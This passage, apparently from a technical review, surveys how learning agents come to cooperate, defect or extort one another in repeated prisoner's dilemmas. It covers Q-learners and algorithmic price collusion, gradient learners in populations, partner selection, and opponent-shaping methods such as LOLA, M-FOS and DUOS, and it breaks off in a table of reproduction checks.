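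The forced-deviation test can't fully settle the dispute. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a proof that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. Two examples with the conventional payoffs and δ = 0.9 show how.

Suppose learner A always cooperates and learner B plays tit-for-tat. If the experimenter forces A to defect once, B retaliates for one round and then both cooperate again. A earns 29.3 in total, less than the 30 it would earn by not deviating, so the punishment seems to work. But A never retaliates, so B could earn 50 by always defecting. Forcing B to defect once would show that B gains by defecting, because it earns 32 rather than 30.

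Now suppose B retaliates for one round and then cooperates again, whatever A did in that round. The forced deviation again earns A 29.3. But A could defect in every round, earning 5 and 1 alternately, for a total of 31.05. A test that forces a single defection would not detect that repeated defection earns more.

A complete test has to rule out every profitable deviation by either learner. Listing all possible strategies is feasible with two prices but not with 15. It is also unnecessary, because once the rival's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply is a decision problem with 225 states, which standard dynamic programming can solve. Solving it for each learner shows whether they are at an equilibrium. The forced deviation shows how the rival responds to a price cut, so a researcher who wants to establish collusion should run both tests.

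*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports results run by run because averages could hide runs that behave differently. It measures the deviator's profit over 100 rounds, starting with the deviation. The punishment pattern appeared in every run that had reached equilibrium play, but also in about 20% of the runs in which the deviation was profitable. In those runs, the punishment was too weak to deter the price cut, and further learning did not strengthen it. A visible price response is therefore weak evidence of deterrence unless the researcher also reports whether the deviation was profitable.

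Meylahn and Schäfer answer the objection about exploration by keeping the exploration rate constant. Their learners still spend most of their time in cooperative profiles over a large part of the parameter range, so cooperation does not require exploration to vanish. This does not show that Calvano and colleagues' learners were at an equilibrium, since that model has many more prices and a different exploration schedule. Meylahn and Schäfer do not call their result collusion, because that would require showing that firms have an incentive to use such algorithms.

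The dispute matters for regulation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* treats the learned strategies as a set of punishment paths, one for each firm that might deviate, and proposes detecting and dismantling these instead of acting on high prices directly. That could work where punishment keeps prices high, but Banchio and Mantegazza found that learners without memory could cooperate even though they had no means of retaliating. A regulator that looked only for punishment would clear those algorithms even when they kept prices high.

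Q-learners also might not be able to collude in a real market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn while selling. The paper's algorithm converges to a rule that punishes a deviation for one round and then returns to cooperation. But a firm could program this rule directly or train an algorithm in simulation before using it, so slow learning only partly protects against collusion.

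### What a reported cooperation rate depends on

How often Q-learners cooperate depends on their settings, so a figure such as 80% is hard to interpret without them. With payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, Q-learners should mostly defect at δ = 0.65 and mostly cooperate at δ = 0.75. The review by Zheng and colleagues maps how much two Q-learners cooperate at different learning rates and discount factors, and finds separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection.

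Learners without memory have no cooperative equilibrium, and learners that remember one round have up to two. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) found three examples of equilibria for learners that remember two rounds, some of them variants of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. It also proved that equilibria in memory-two strategies remain equilibria when learners can remember more. Longer memory adds possible outcomes, so a result for one-round memory may not hold for longer memory.

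Starting estimates matter most when learning is short or nearly free of noise. In Barfuss and Meylahn's noise-free model, they alone determined whether a pair reached cooperation. Schaefer found that they mattered much less for Q-learners with one round of memory and constant exploration between 0.01 and 0.1, where the boundary between cooperation and defection was robust to both optimistic and pessimistic starting values. But starting estimates still affected Meylahn and Schäfer's slower learners after 200 million rounds, so researchers should vary them in each new setting instead of assuming that their effect fades.

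Schaefer also compared the Q-learners' cooperation rates with those of people in laboratory games under similar conditions, and the correlations were consistently above 0.8. The two groups may still use different strategies to cooperate. The Q-learners' robust cooperative strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which was never common among the people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data.

Even the direction of exploration's effect on cooperation can change with the setup. More exploration makes cooperation harder for Meylahn and Schäfer's learners. But in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an intermediate level of exploration left cooperation as the only outcome that attracted the learners. These learners are of the actor–critic type, which stores a policy separately from its value estimates, and they play a prisoner's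 dilemma in which their moves also change the environment.

The outcome also depends on whether agents learn moves or strategies. In one experiment in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a population of actor–critic learners chose among 100 reactive strategies instead of choosing moves. With b = 5 and c = 1, the learners first favoured ALLD, then tit-for-tat, and then generous tit-for-tat. After that they cycled between generous tit-for-tat, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move, and cooperation stayed close to 100%. Tit-for-tat is never stable for learners that choose move by move, but here it was a step on the way to cooperation.

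## What gradient learners settle on

Gradient learners change their strategies gradually, whereas Q-learners that remember one round jump from one deterministic strategy to another when two of their estimates change order. A gradient learner's strategy is a list of probabilities. At each step, it shifts every probability in the direction that raises its own expected payoff, by the slope of the payoff in that probability times the learning rate. A probability that would pass 0 or 1 stops there. Each learner treats the other's current strategy as fixed, which makes it a naive learner. The next section covers learners that anticipate each other's changes, which behave differently.

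### The one-round game

At the conventional payoffs, the slope of a player's payoff in its own cooperation probability is −(1 + q), where q is the partner's probability. Two learners that start at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.01 each have a slope of −1.5, so both drop to 0.485 after one step and keep falling until they reach 0. Nothing slows them near 0 or 1, so with very small steps, a pair that starts at 0.99 reaches exactly 0 after about 0.69 units of time, far sooner than softmax policy gradient gets close to 0.

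Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000, proved that two players who follow their gradients in very small steps reach one of two outcomes in any game with two actions each. Either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or the strategies keep cycling while the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. Each player's gradient is a linear function of only the other's probability of choosing an action, so the paper classifies all possible paths by locating the point where both gradients are zero. In matching pennies this point is (1/2, 1/2), and the players can circle around it for ever. In the prisoner's dilemma with conventional payoffs it is (−1, −1), which is outside the range of valid probabilities, so every path ends with both players defecting.

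The theorem assumes that each player can see the other's exact probability. It also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate. It determines the outcome of the one-round prisoner's dilemma because that game has a single equilibrium, but the repeated game has many equilibria, and its payoffs are not linear in the learners' probabilities.

### When cooperating more pays

A learner with a reactive strategy adjusts a and f, its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. In the donation game its long-run payoff is bx₂ − cx₁, and the partner's cooperation rate x₂ equals f₂ + r₂x₁, where r₂ is the partner's degree of reciprocity. Substituting this into the payoff gives

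bf₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

The player's strategy affects this payoff only through x₁, and raising either a₁ or f₁ raises x₁. Cooperating more raises the payoff exactly when r₂ is greater than c/b, because each extra act of cooperation lowers it by c but leads the partner to cooperate r₂ more times, each worth b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold for the partner's reciprocity, a − f, is 0.5. Against a partner with a = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the learner's payoff is 0.2 + 0.1x₁, where x₁ is the learner's cooperation rate. A learner who cooperates in 65.6% of rounds earns 0.266 and could earn 0.3 by always cooperating. Against a partner with a = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the payoff is 0.2 − 0.1x₁, so the same learner does best by always defecting. The learner's own reciprocity does not affect the sign of the x₁ term.

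It matters which of the two probabilities changes faster. A learner uses a only after its partner cooperates and f only after its partner defects, so the slope in a is proportional to x₂ and the slope in f to 1 − x₂. Therefore, among defectors, f falls quickly while a hardly changes.

The threshold is fixed in the donation game, but at the conventional payoffs it depends on how often each player cooperates. Cooperating more against a reactive partner then raises a player's payoff when r₂ exceeds (1 + x₂)/(4 − x₁). This threshold is about 1/4 when both players nearly always defect and about 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate, so reciprocators can draw a partner out of defection more easily than they can hold it at full cooperation.

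### Why two learners usually end at ALLD

Two learners that start with the same strategy and learning rate stay identical. If their degree of reciprocity is below the threshold c/b, they lower both a and f. Their reciprocity can still rise, because f may fall faster than a, but Wolfe and Plotkin prove that it never crosses the threshold if the learning rate is moderate (at most 0.25 when b = 1 and c = 0.5). Above the threshold, both probabilities rise. A few paths stall at the threshold, where neither learner can gain or lose by changing.

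Biologists found the same pattern using *adaptive dynamics*, which models a population where everyone plays almost the same strategy and rare mutants differ from it only slightly. Identical gradient learners follow the same equation. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a "cooperation rewarding zone" of reactive strategies. Populations inside the zone move towards the edge between tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat, while those outside it move towards lower payoffs.

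The zone is small. If a and f are equally likely to take any value, a strategy has r above c/b with probability (1 − c/b)²/2, which is 1/8 at c/b = 1/2. Two learners who choose their starting strategies independently are therefore both above the threshold in only one of 64 pairs. If only one of them is, that learner starts to cooperate less and its partner more, and the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first. The problem remains when strategies are not limited to reactive ones. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* checked a grid of 6,561 memory-one strategies at b/c = 10, which is very favourable to cooperation. All four cooperation probabilities were falling at 3,269 of the points and rising at only 1,424.

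In these simulations, most pairs of learners ended up defecting. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* started 100,000 pairs from random memory-one strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1, and let each learner adopt a nearby strategy whenever it earned a higher payoff, which is a random search rather than an exact gradient. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 1,000 pairs of reactive gradient learners with a little noise in each update, and 98.9% of the pairs were cooperating in fewer than 5% of rounds by step 1,240. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), learners with one round of memory estimated their gradients from sampled play, in matches that ended with probability 0.05 after each round. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the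 payoffs made it the dominant action, so the game was no longer a dilemma.

How much a pair cooperates at the start is a poor predictor of where it ends up. Two ALLC players and two tit-for-tat players both begin with full cooperation. The tit-for-tat pair keeps cooperating, but ALLC has a reciprocity of 0, so each ALLC learner soon learns that defecting gives a higher payoff.

### A population whose members learn at different speeds

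Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a single population of 2,500 reactive learners. At each step, every learner played all the others and itself, then adjusted its strategy along the gradient of its average payoff. They set b = 1 and c = 0.5, kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, and drew the starting strategies uniformly at random from that range. After the random start, the process was deterministic. In one simulation, all learners had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, each had its own fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.39, averaging 0.2.

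The population with equal rates converged to ALLD, with payoffs near 0. The population with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of about one half, and its members received almost 0.5 a round, the payoff for full cooperation.

Both populations become less forgiving at first. The average degree of reciprocity among random strategies is 0, well below the threshold, and a calculation shows that against this starting population every learner's payoff falls as a or f rises. A learner at a = f = 0.5 has a slope of −0.25 in each, so its first step lowers both probabilities by almost 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.39 and by 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01.

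The learning rate matters because the gradient soon changes direction. Once most of the population defects, a learner's forgiveness f falls 999 times as fast as its a. By then, fast learners have lost much of both, but a slow learner that began with a high a still has it and now loses little besides forgiveness. At a rate of 0.01, a learner with f = 0.5 in a population of pure defectors loses all its forgiveness in 100 steps, while its a drops by only about 0.0005.

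Eventually every learner has f at its minimum, and they differ only in a. They then change very slowly, because hardly anyone cooperates and so learners rarely have a cooperation to respond to. The outcome depends on the distribution of a at this point. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by swapping the learning rates of two populations once they had reached this stage. The population that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after every learner was given the same sufficiently low rate, and the one that had started with equal rates still went to ALLD after it was given varied rates.

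On arrival, the equal-rate population had the higher average a, but the varied population had more learners with a near the top of the range. These learners matter more than the average because two strong reciprocators keep responding to each other's cooperation by cooperating. When both have a = 0.999, one extra cooperation leads on average to about 250 cooperations by each player. The table uses Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for the slope in a population of only ALLD and tit-for-tat players.

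| Learner's a | Share of tit-for-tat players above which it raises a |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (ALLD) | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 (tit-for-tat) | 0.0008% |

Near-perfect reciprocators can remain reciprocal among a mass of defectors even when they make up only one player in 2,500 (0.04%). They can also make slightly less reciprocal learners more reciprocal. Those learners then have the same effect on learners less reciprocal still, until even the defectors get a higher payoff from reciprocating.

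Wolfe and Plotkin proved part of this. One of their theorems, which applies to the full model, gives a condition on the distribution of a that guarantees convergence to ALLD. The equal-rate population did not meet this condition when it first lost its forgiveness but had met it by step 1,900, so it was certain to end at ALLD. The matching condition for tit-for-tat holds only if f cannot rise, which is unrealistic because f starts to rise once everyone's reciprocity exceeds c/b. The varied population left the unforgiving state before it met that condition, so the only evidence for its rise to cooperation is the simulation. Around step 4,600 the learners near tit-for-tat began to forgive, the rest followed, and by step 5,800 all had a = 0.999, with an average f of 0.41.

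A second theorem covers populations in which everyone has a = 0.999. Learners in such a population all have no reason to change f only if everyone has f = 0.499. Their reciprocity is then exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does. Generous tit-for-tat is therefore a resting point, but if all learners become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity falls below c/b, and a population with equal learning rates provably never returns. With varied rates, simulated populations recovered in all 500 trials with random shocks, because the slow learners again kept their reciprocity while the others lost theirs. The resting point is also slow to reach. At step 25,000 one learner was still exploiting the others with an a of about 0.68, and bringing it back took billions of further updates in a smaller model.

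In further simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, cooperation became more common as b/c rose and as learning rates varied more. Some values of b/c were too low for any amount of variation to help. With 10 learners the outcome often depended on chance, while with 1,000 the same settings nearly always gave the same result.

Varied learning rates preserve reciprocity that the population started with but don't create it, so they would not help a population that began without any high values of a. They are sufficient for cooperation in this game but not necessary, because a population with equal rates also ended near generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update. The result also depends on learners knowing their exact slope against the whole population. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open what happens when each learner samples only a few opponents, or when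 strategies can also depend on a player's own last move.

### Learning from chance encounters

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 learners with memory-one strategies and the conventional payoffs. Matches lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After each match, both players took one gradient step against the partner they had just met, with a learning rate of 0.001. When learners kept the same partner throughout, the average payoff fell close to 1, the payoff of mutual defection. When they were paired at random before every match, the average first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff of full cooperation.

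The learners follow a path similar to the one Wolfe and Plotkin describe. Most move towards defection, but some strategies near tit-for-tat survive because the starting population is diverse. Once defection is common, these survivors gain by cooperating and forgiving more, which rewards others for cooperating with them. A population that starts entirely at ALLD stays there no matter how often its members change partners.

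The number of partners also affects what learners settle on. McAvoy and colleagues divided the 1,000 learners into closed groups and found that groups only slightly larger than a pair did not reliably cooperate. They found no simple minimum size for reliable cooperation. At payoffs of T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, taking turns exploiting each other pays an average of 4, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Large groups learned to take turns at these payoffs, while most fixed pairs learned to defect. But mixing did not help in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players do best by settling into different roles. Fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff in that game, and the mixed population did not.

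McAvoy and colleagues' learners cooperated when learning rates were equal, whereas Wolfe and Plotkin's defected. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief, random encounters in McAvoy and colleagues' model. This is probably not the whole explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues also solved an equation for an infinitely large population of reactive learners, and that population cooperated too. In it, each strategy moves along its average slope over all possible partners. Other differences between the models favour cooperation. At the conventional payoffs, a partner's reciprocity needs to exceed only about 1/4 to draw a learner out of defection, compared with 1/2 in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations. McAvoy and colleagues' main starting distribution puts more learners near the extremes, including tit-for-tat, although an even distribution gave similar results. Their learners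 also stop at 0 after each encounter, so one that already always defects does not change when it meets another defector but can still learn from a reciprocator. Running either model with the other's payoffs and update rule would show which of these differences matters most.

### Leaving a partner

Cooperation can also survive among learners without memory if they can change partners. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) give each agent a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts by softmax policy gradient. An agent plays a short episode of H rounds, starting with a random partner. After each round, a fixed rule determines whether it keeps that partner or draws a new one. Under the Out-for-Tat rule, the two stay together only if both cooperated.

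With two rounds, the incentive takes only a few lines to derive. Cooperating costs c in each round, or 2c in all. Suppose the population's cooperation probabilities have mean m and variance V. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and partners who cooperated are more cooperative than average. Its second partner cooperates with probability m + V. First-round cooperation therefore earns an extra bV in the second round, and the agents learn to cooperate more when

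bV > 2c.

If everyone cooperates with the same probability, V is 0 and there is nothing to gain by keeping a partner. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so the condition requires b to be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues state the weaker requirement b > 4c, but their formula implies the stricter one. Longer episodes relax the condition because the benefit of keeping a good partner then lasts for more rounds.

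Staying together only when both defected gives exactly the same incentive, because it leaves defectors stuck with each other. But Russell and colleagues prove that agents end up always defecting if they always stay or always leave. Always staying leads to defection because a partner without memory cannot respond to how the agent treats it.

Even when the condition holds, the average dynamics provably stop short of full cooperation, because V shrinks as agents become more alike and the reward for cooperating disappears. In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population split into a group that almost always cooperated and a group that almost always defected. The starting strategies had a variance of 0.05, below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so under the average dynamics alone cooperation would decline at first. Random differences in the agents' experiences added the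 missing variation. In another test, every agent started at 0.5, and a cooperative group formed only when the learning rate was high enough for chance to make the agents' strategies diverge.

Partner selection thus replaces the reciprocity threshold with a threshold on variety. The punishment comes from the rule for leaving, which the modellers impose, but Russell and colleagues cite simulations in which agents that could also learn when to leave adopted Out-for-Tat on their own.

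## Learners that take account of each other's learning

A naive gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed, so it overlooks one reason to reciprocate. If a learner returns cooperation and punishes defection, its partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating, and the partner's next update then raises the learner's own payoff. *Opponent shaping* means choosing moves or updates with their effect on the partner's learning in mind. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate the other player's learning. This definition includes both exploiting a partner and drawing it into mutual cooperation, and the same methods can do either.

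### A gradient that includes the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed the method now known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after its partner has taken one naive step:

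V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

and η is the partner's learning rate. If the step is small, this payoff is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. The partner's payoff depends on θ₁, so its step does too, and a LOLA learner takes the slope of that step as well. Foerster and colleagues hold ∇₂V₁ constant while doing so, which gives the update direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive gradient. The second is a sum over the numbers in the partner's strategy, and each number contributes the learner's gain from a rise in that number times the learner's influence on the partner's update of it.

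In the one-round game with the conventional payoffs, the slope of the partner's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + p), where p is the learner's probability of cooperating. The partner therefore moves toward defection faster when the learner cooperates more. The second term is −η(4 − p), which is negative, so a LOLA learner abandons cooperation sooner than a naive one. Shaping can support cooperation only if players can respond to earlier moves.

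Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, which are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each reduced by 2. If two reactive learners start with a = f = 0.5, each cooperates half the time whatever the other does. With long-run average payoffs, the naive slope is −0.5 for both a and f. The LOLA correction is +2η for a and −2η for f, because a more reciprocal learner gives its partner more reason to cooperate. At η = 0.5, the full slopes are +0.5 for a and −1.5 for f. The learner becomes more likely to return cooperation and much less likely to forgive defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

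In the experiments, each learner had a memory-one strategy and a discount factor of 0.96, and calculated its gradients exactly. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost the −2 of mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation, and most of them cooperated at the start and then copied each other's last move. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive ones. The figure for naive learners suggests the measure is loose, since a group averaging −1.98 can hardly have cooperated a fifth of the time. LOLA pairs that estimated their gradients from sampled play averaged −1.17.

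They also paired different kinds of learner. A second-order LOLA learner assumes that its partner uses LOLA. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA earns a higher payoff against every partner in the table, but one that looks a level further ahead against a LOLA learner lowers both agents' payoffs. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA would not start an arms race, but they had tested only gradient-based rules. They warned that an adversary with a broader search method might still exploit LOLA, and five years later such an adversary did exploit it.

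### What a shaper has to know

A LOLA learner needs access to its partner's strategy, payoffs and learning rate, and its prediction is correct only if the partner is naive. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for access to the strategy by fitting a model of it to the partner's observed moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, a grid world where a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point and the other player loses 2 points. LOLA learners with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those with a fitted model about 60%. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

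LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, called the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects the other to yield to its influence and makes no allowance for being influenced itself. According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA's correction term can also be nonzero at a stable resting point, so LOLA learners may move away from it. *COLA* fits both players' update functions together so that each anticipates the other correctly.

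LOLA's results also depend on how a program encodes a strategy. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two neural networks different weights that produced identical behaviour. After one LOLA update, the two behaved very differently. LOLA learners with neural networks often ended in unconditional defection, and a simple change of coordinates in the table of five probabilities stopped LOLA from finding tit-for-tat. Their replacement, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in the weights or probabilities, and assumes that the partner updates in the same way. They proved that the ideal version of POLA gives the same result for any encoding. That version usually requires too much computation, but the approximations they tested learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA.

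*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which uses trial and error instead of derivatives. M-FOS treats a whole match as a single step in a larger game. A network takes both players' latest strategies as input and chooses its own strategy for the next match, after which the partner learns as usual. Training rewards the network for its total payoff over 100 matches, so it can accept a loss now to change what the partner does much later. M-FOS needs no model of the partner's learning rule. At LOLA's payoffs, it averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The paper reports that M-FOS rediscovered the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson and also learned to exploit LOLA.

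Two newer methods work through the partner's estimated values. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) influences the partner's estimates of what each move is worth, but works only with discrete moves. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, explain its successor, Advantage Alignment, which also handles continuous actions. An action's *advantage* is how much more it is worth than the player's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces a learner's advantage A₁ with

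A₁(t) + βδ [Σₖ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t),

where k runs over the earlier rounds, A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. Take β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +2 for its partner. If the learner's advantage in the only earlier round was +1, the modified value is −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62, and the learner moves towards cooperating. If it was −1, the value is −2.62. The formula thus makes a learner return both benefits and harms, without simulating any of the partner's updates.

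| Method | Information about the partner that it uses |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Strategy (known or fitted), payoffs, and an assumed naive learning step |
| POLA | Strategy (known or fitted), payoffs, and an assumed penalised learning step |
| M-FOS | Strategy in matrix games, rewards in the Coin Game |
| SHAPER, the method of *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* | Only its own record of play, which it remembers from match to match |
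| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Estimates of the partner's values, learned from the partner's rewards |

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

M-FOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves only after Lu and colleagues had first paired them with naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why that order works. They studied *learning-aware* agents, which maximise their total payoff over many matches while their partners learn. They used the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, which is LOLA's game without the payoff shift.

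The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion. A naive learner scores higher against an extortioner by cooperating more, so it moves towards cooperation, and the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain. Learning-aware agents found extortionate strategies even when they started from unconditional defection.

Two extortioners playing each other at first earn only the payoff of mutual defection, but each rewards the other for cooperating more, so each does better by cooperating more. When Meulemans and colleagues paired two agents that had learned to extort naive learners, both moved from extortion to cooperation.

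A group made up only of learning-aware agents did not escape mutual defection. These agents update only after a long series of matches, so they never see each other learn and get no evidence that defecting now makes a partner less cooperative later. In a group that also includes naive learners, playing the naive learners moves a learning-aware agent from defection towards extortion, and playing other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in these mixed groups, because an agent can profit by getting the naive learners to stop defecting. The mixed groups cooperated reliably across 32 random seeds.

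The same reasoning explains LOLA's success and one of its failures. A LOLA learner simulates a naive partner that starts from its real partner's current strategy. After one or a few simulated steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner's learning, so the LOLA learner has an incentive to cooperate. After 20 steps, the simulated partner has become an easily led naive learner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that payoffs between LOLA learners fell as the look-ahead grew longer. To check the cause, they froze a strategy from the 20-step runs and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner gave in to extortion, so the low payoffs had come from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

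Those results used exact payoffs. For agents that learn from sampled play, Meulemans and colleagues derived a training rule called COALA-PG. Their naive learners update on a batch of parallel matches, so each action has only a small effect on what they learn. The rule adds up these small effects instead of averaging them away. Agents trained with it cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they had. They defected little in the early matches and exploited the naive learners towards the end. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting, as did the rest of its group, because that rule gives too much weight to the current match.

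### Adapting to a partner within a match

These experiments divide agents into fast, naive learners and slow, learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) by using *sequence models*, networks that read the whole history of a match before each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a match while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. Its weights change more slowly, between matches.

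Weis and colleagues trained agents that each played half of their matches against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player whose five probabilities were random. Matches lasted 100 rounds, and agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had. One training method was a standard actor–critic method, and the other trained a model to predict the course of the match and then favoured moves that did well in the model's simulated continuations. Agents trained with either method reached stable cooperation across ten random seeds.

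Two changes to the experiment each brought back mutual defection. In the first, agents were told at the start of the match either a random player's five probabilities or that their partner was another learner. In the second, agents trained only against another learning agent. This change also removed the preliminary training on matches between random players, so it isolates the effect of the mixed pool less cleanly.

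To trace the cause, Weis and colleagues trained one agent only against random memory-one players, and it learned to identify its partner and switch to a best reply during the match. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a match, and later weight updates reinforced this cooperation.

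On this account, the agents cooperate because each can influence how the other adapts. Revealing the partner's identity could therefore harm cooperation. An agent that knows it faces a learner has no need to probe and adapt, so its partner has no adaptation to influence.

The fixed match length is a reason for caution. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down, starting in the last round and spreading to earlier ones.

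### A discovered update rule, and a check of the earlier ones

People designed the update rules of LOLA and POLA, while in M-FOS and SHAPER the learning happens inside a network that needs retraining for each game. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues used training to discover the update rule itself, in a method called DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). After each 20-round match, a small network receives the agent's payoff table and its record of play. For the opening round and each of the four possible previous outcomes, the record gives how often the situation arose, how often the partner cooperated in it, and the agent's own cooperation probability and average payoff. The network then outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. It has no access to the partner's strategy, payoffs or learning rule.

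Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise an agent's average payoff over 100 matches. The agent's partners were 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners, and 20% players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers added random noise to the network's suggested changes and reinforced those that led to above-average payoffs. They then ran six more rounds of training that included opponents built to exploit the current rule.

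At the conventional payoffs, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the 50 matches, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 and the naive learner 0.90. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's strategy after the first match, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS must have drawn out the naive learner's cooperation by changing its strategy over time.

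Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% at the end. This is weaker evidence for cooperation among selfish learners than it looks, because each copy received the average of the two copies' payoffs during training. Defecting on a cooperating copy lowers that average from 3 to 2.5, so the training objective favoured cooperation between copies.

Lee and colleagues then ran a tournament with nine entrants and no matches between copies. The table shows six of them. The last column is calculated from their pairwise results, excluding those against the naive learner, which several entrants exploited heavily.

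| Method | Average payoff against all opponents | Average without the naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.72 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| POLA variant, fitted model | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| COALA-PG, reconstructed | 1.54 | 1.47 |

DUOS came first in both columns, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It had the best average rescaled score across five games, but it finished fifth in the stag hunt and third in both chicken and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, the rule it discovered had become ordinary policy gradient learning, with no shaping.

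The payoffs were low for a tournament made up mostly of shapers. M-FOS and SHAPER, for example, averaged about 1.4 each against one another, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. Extortion turns into cooperation when both players keep revising their approaches in response to each other, but M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS had finished training before the tournament, which probably limited how far they could adjust to unfamiliar opponents.

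Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for each method, and in most cases they set the pass mark in advance.

| Method | Published result or pass mark | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.06 for LOLA pairs, −1.98 for naive pairs | −1.04 and −1.98 |
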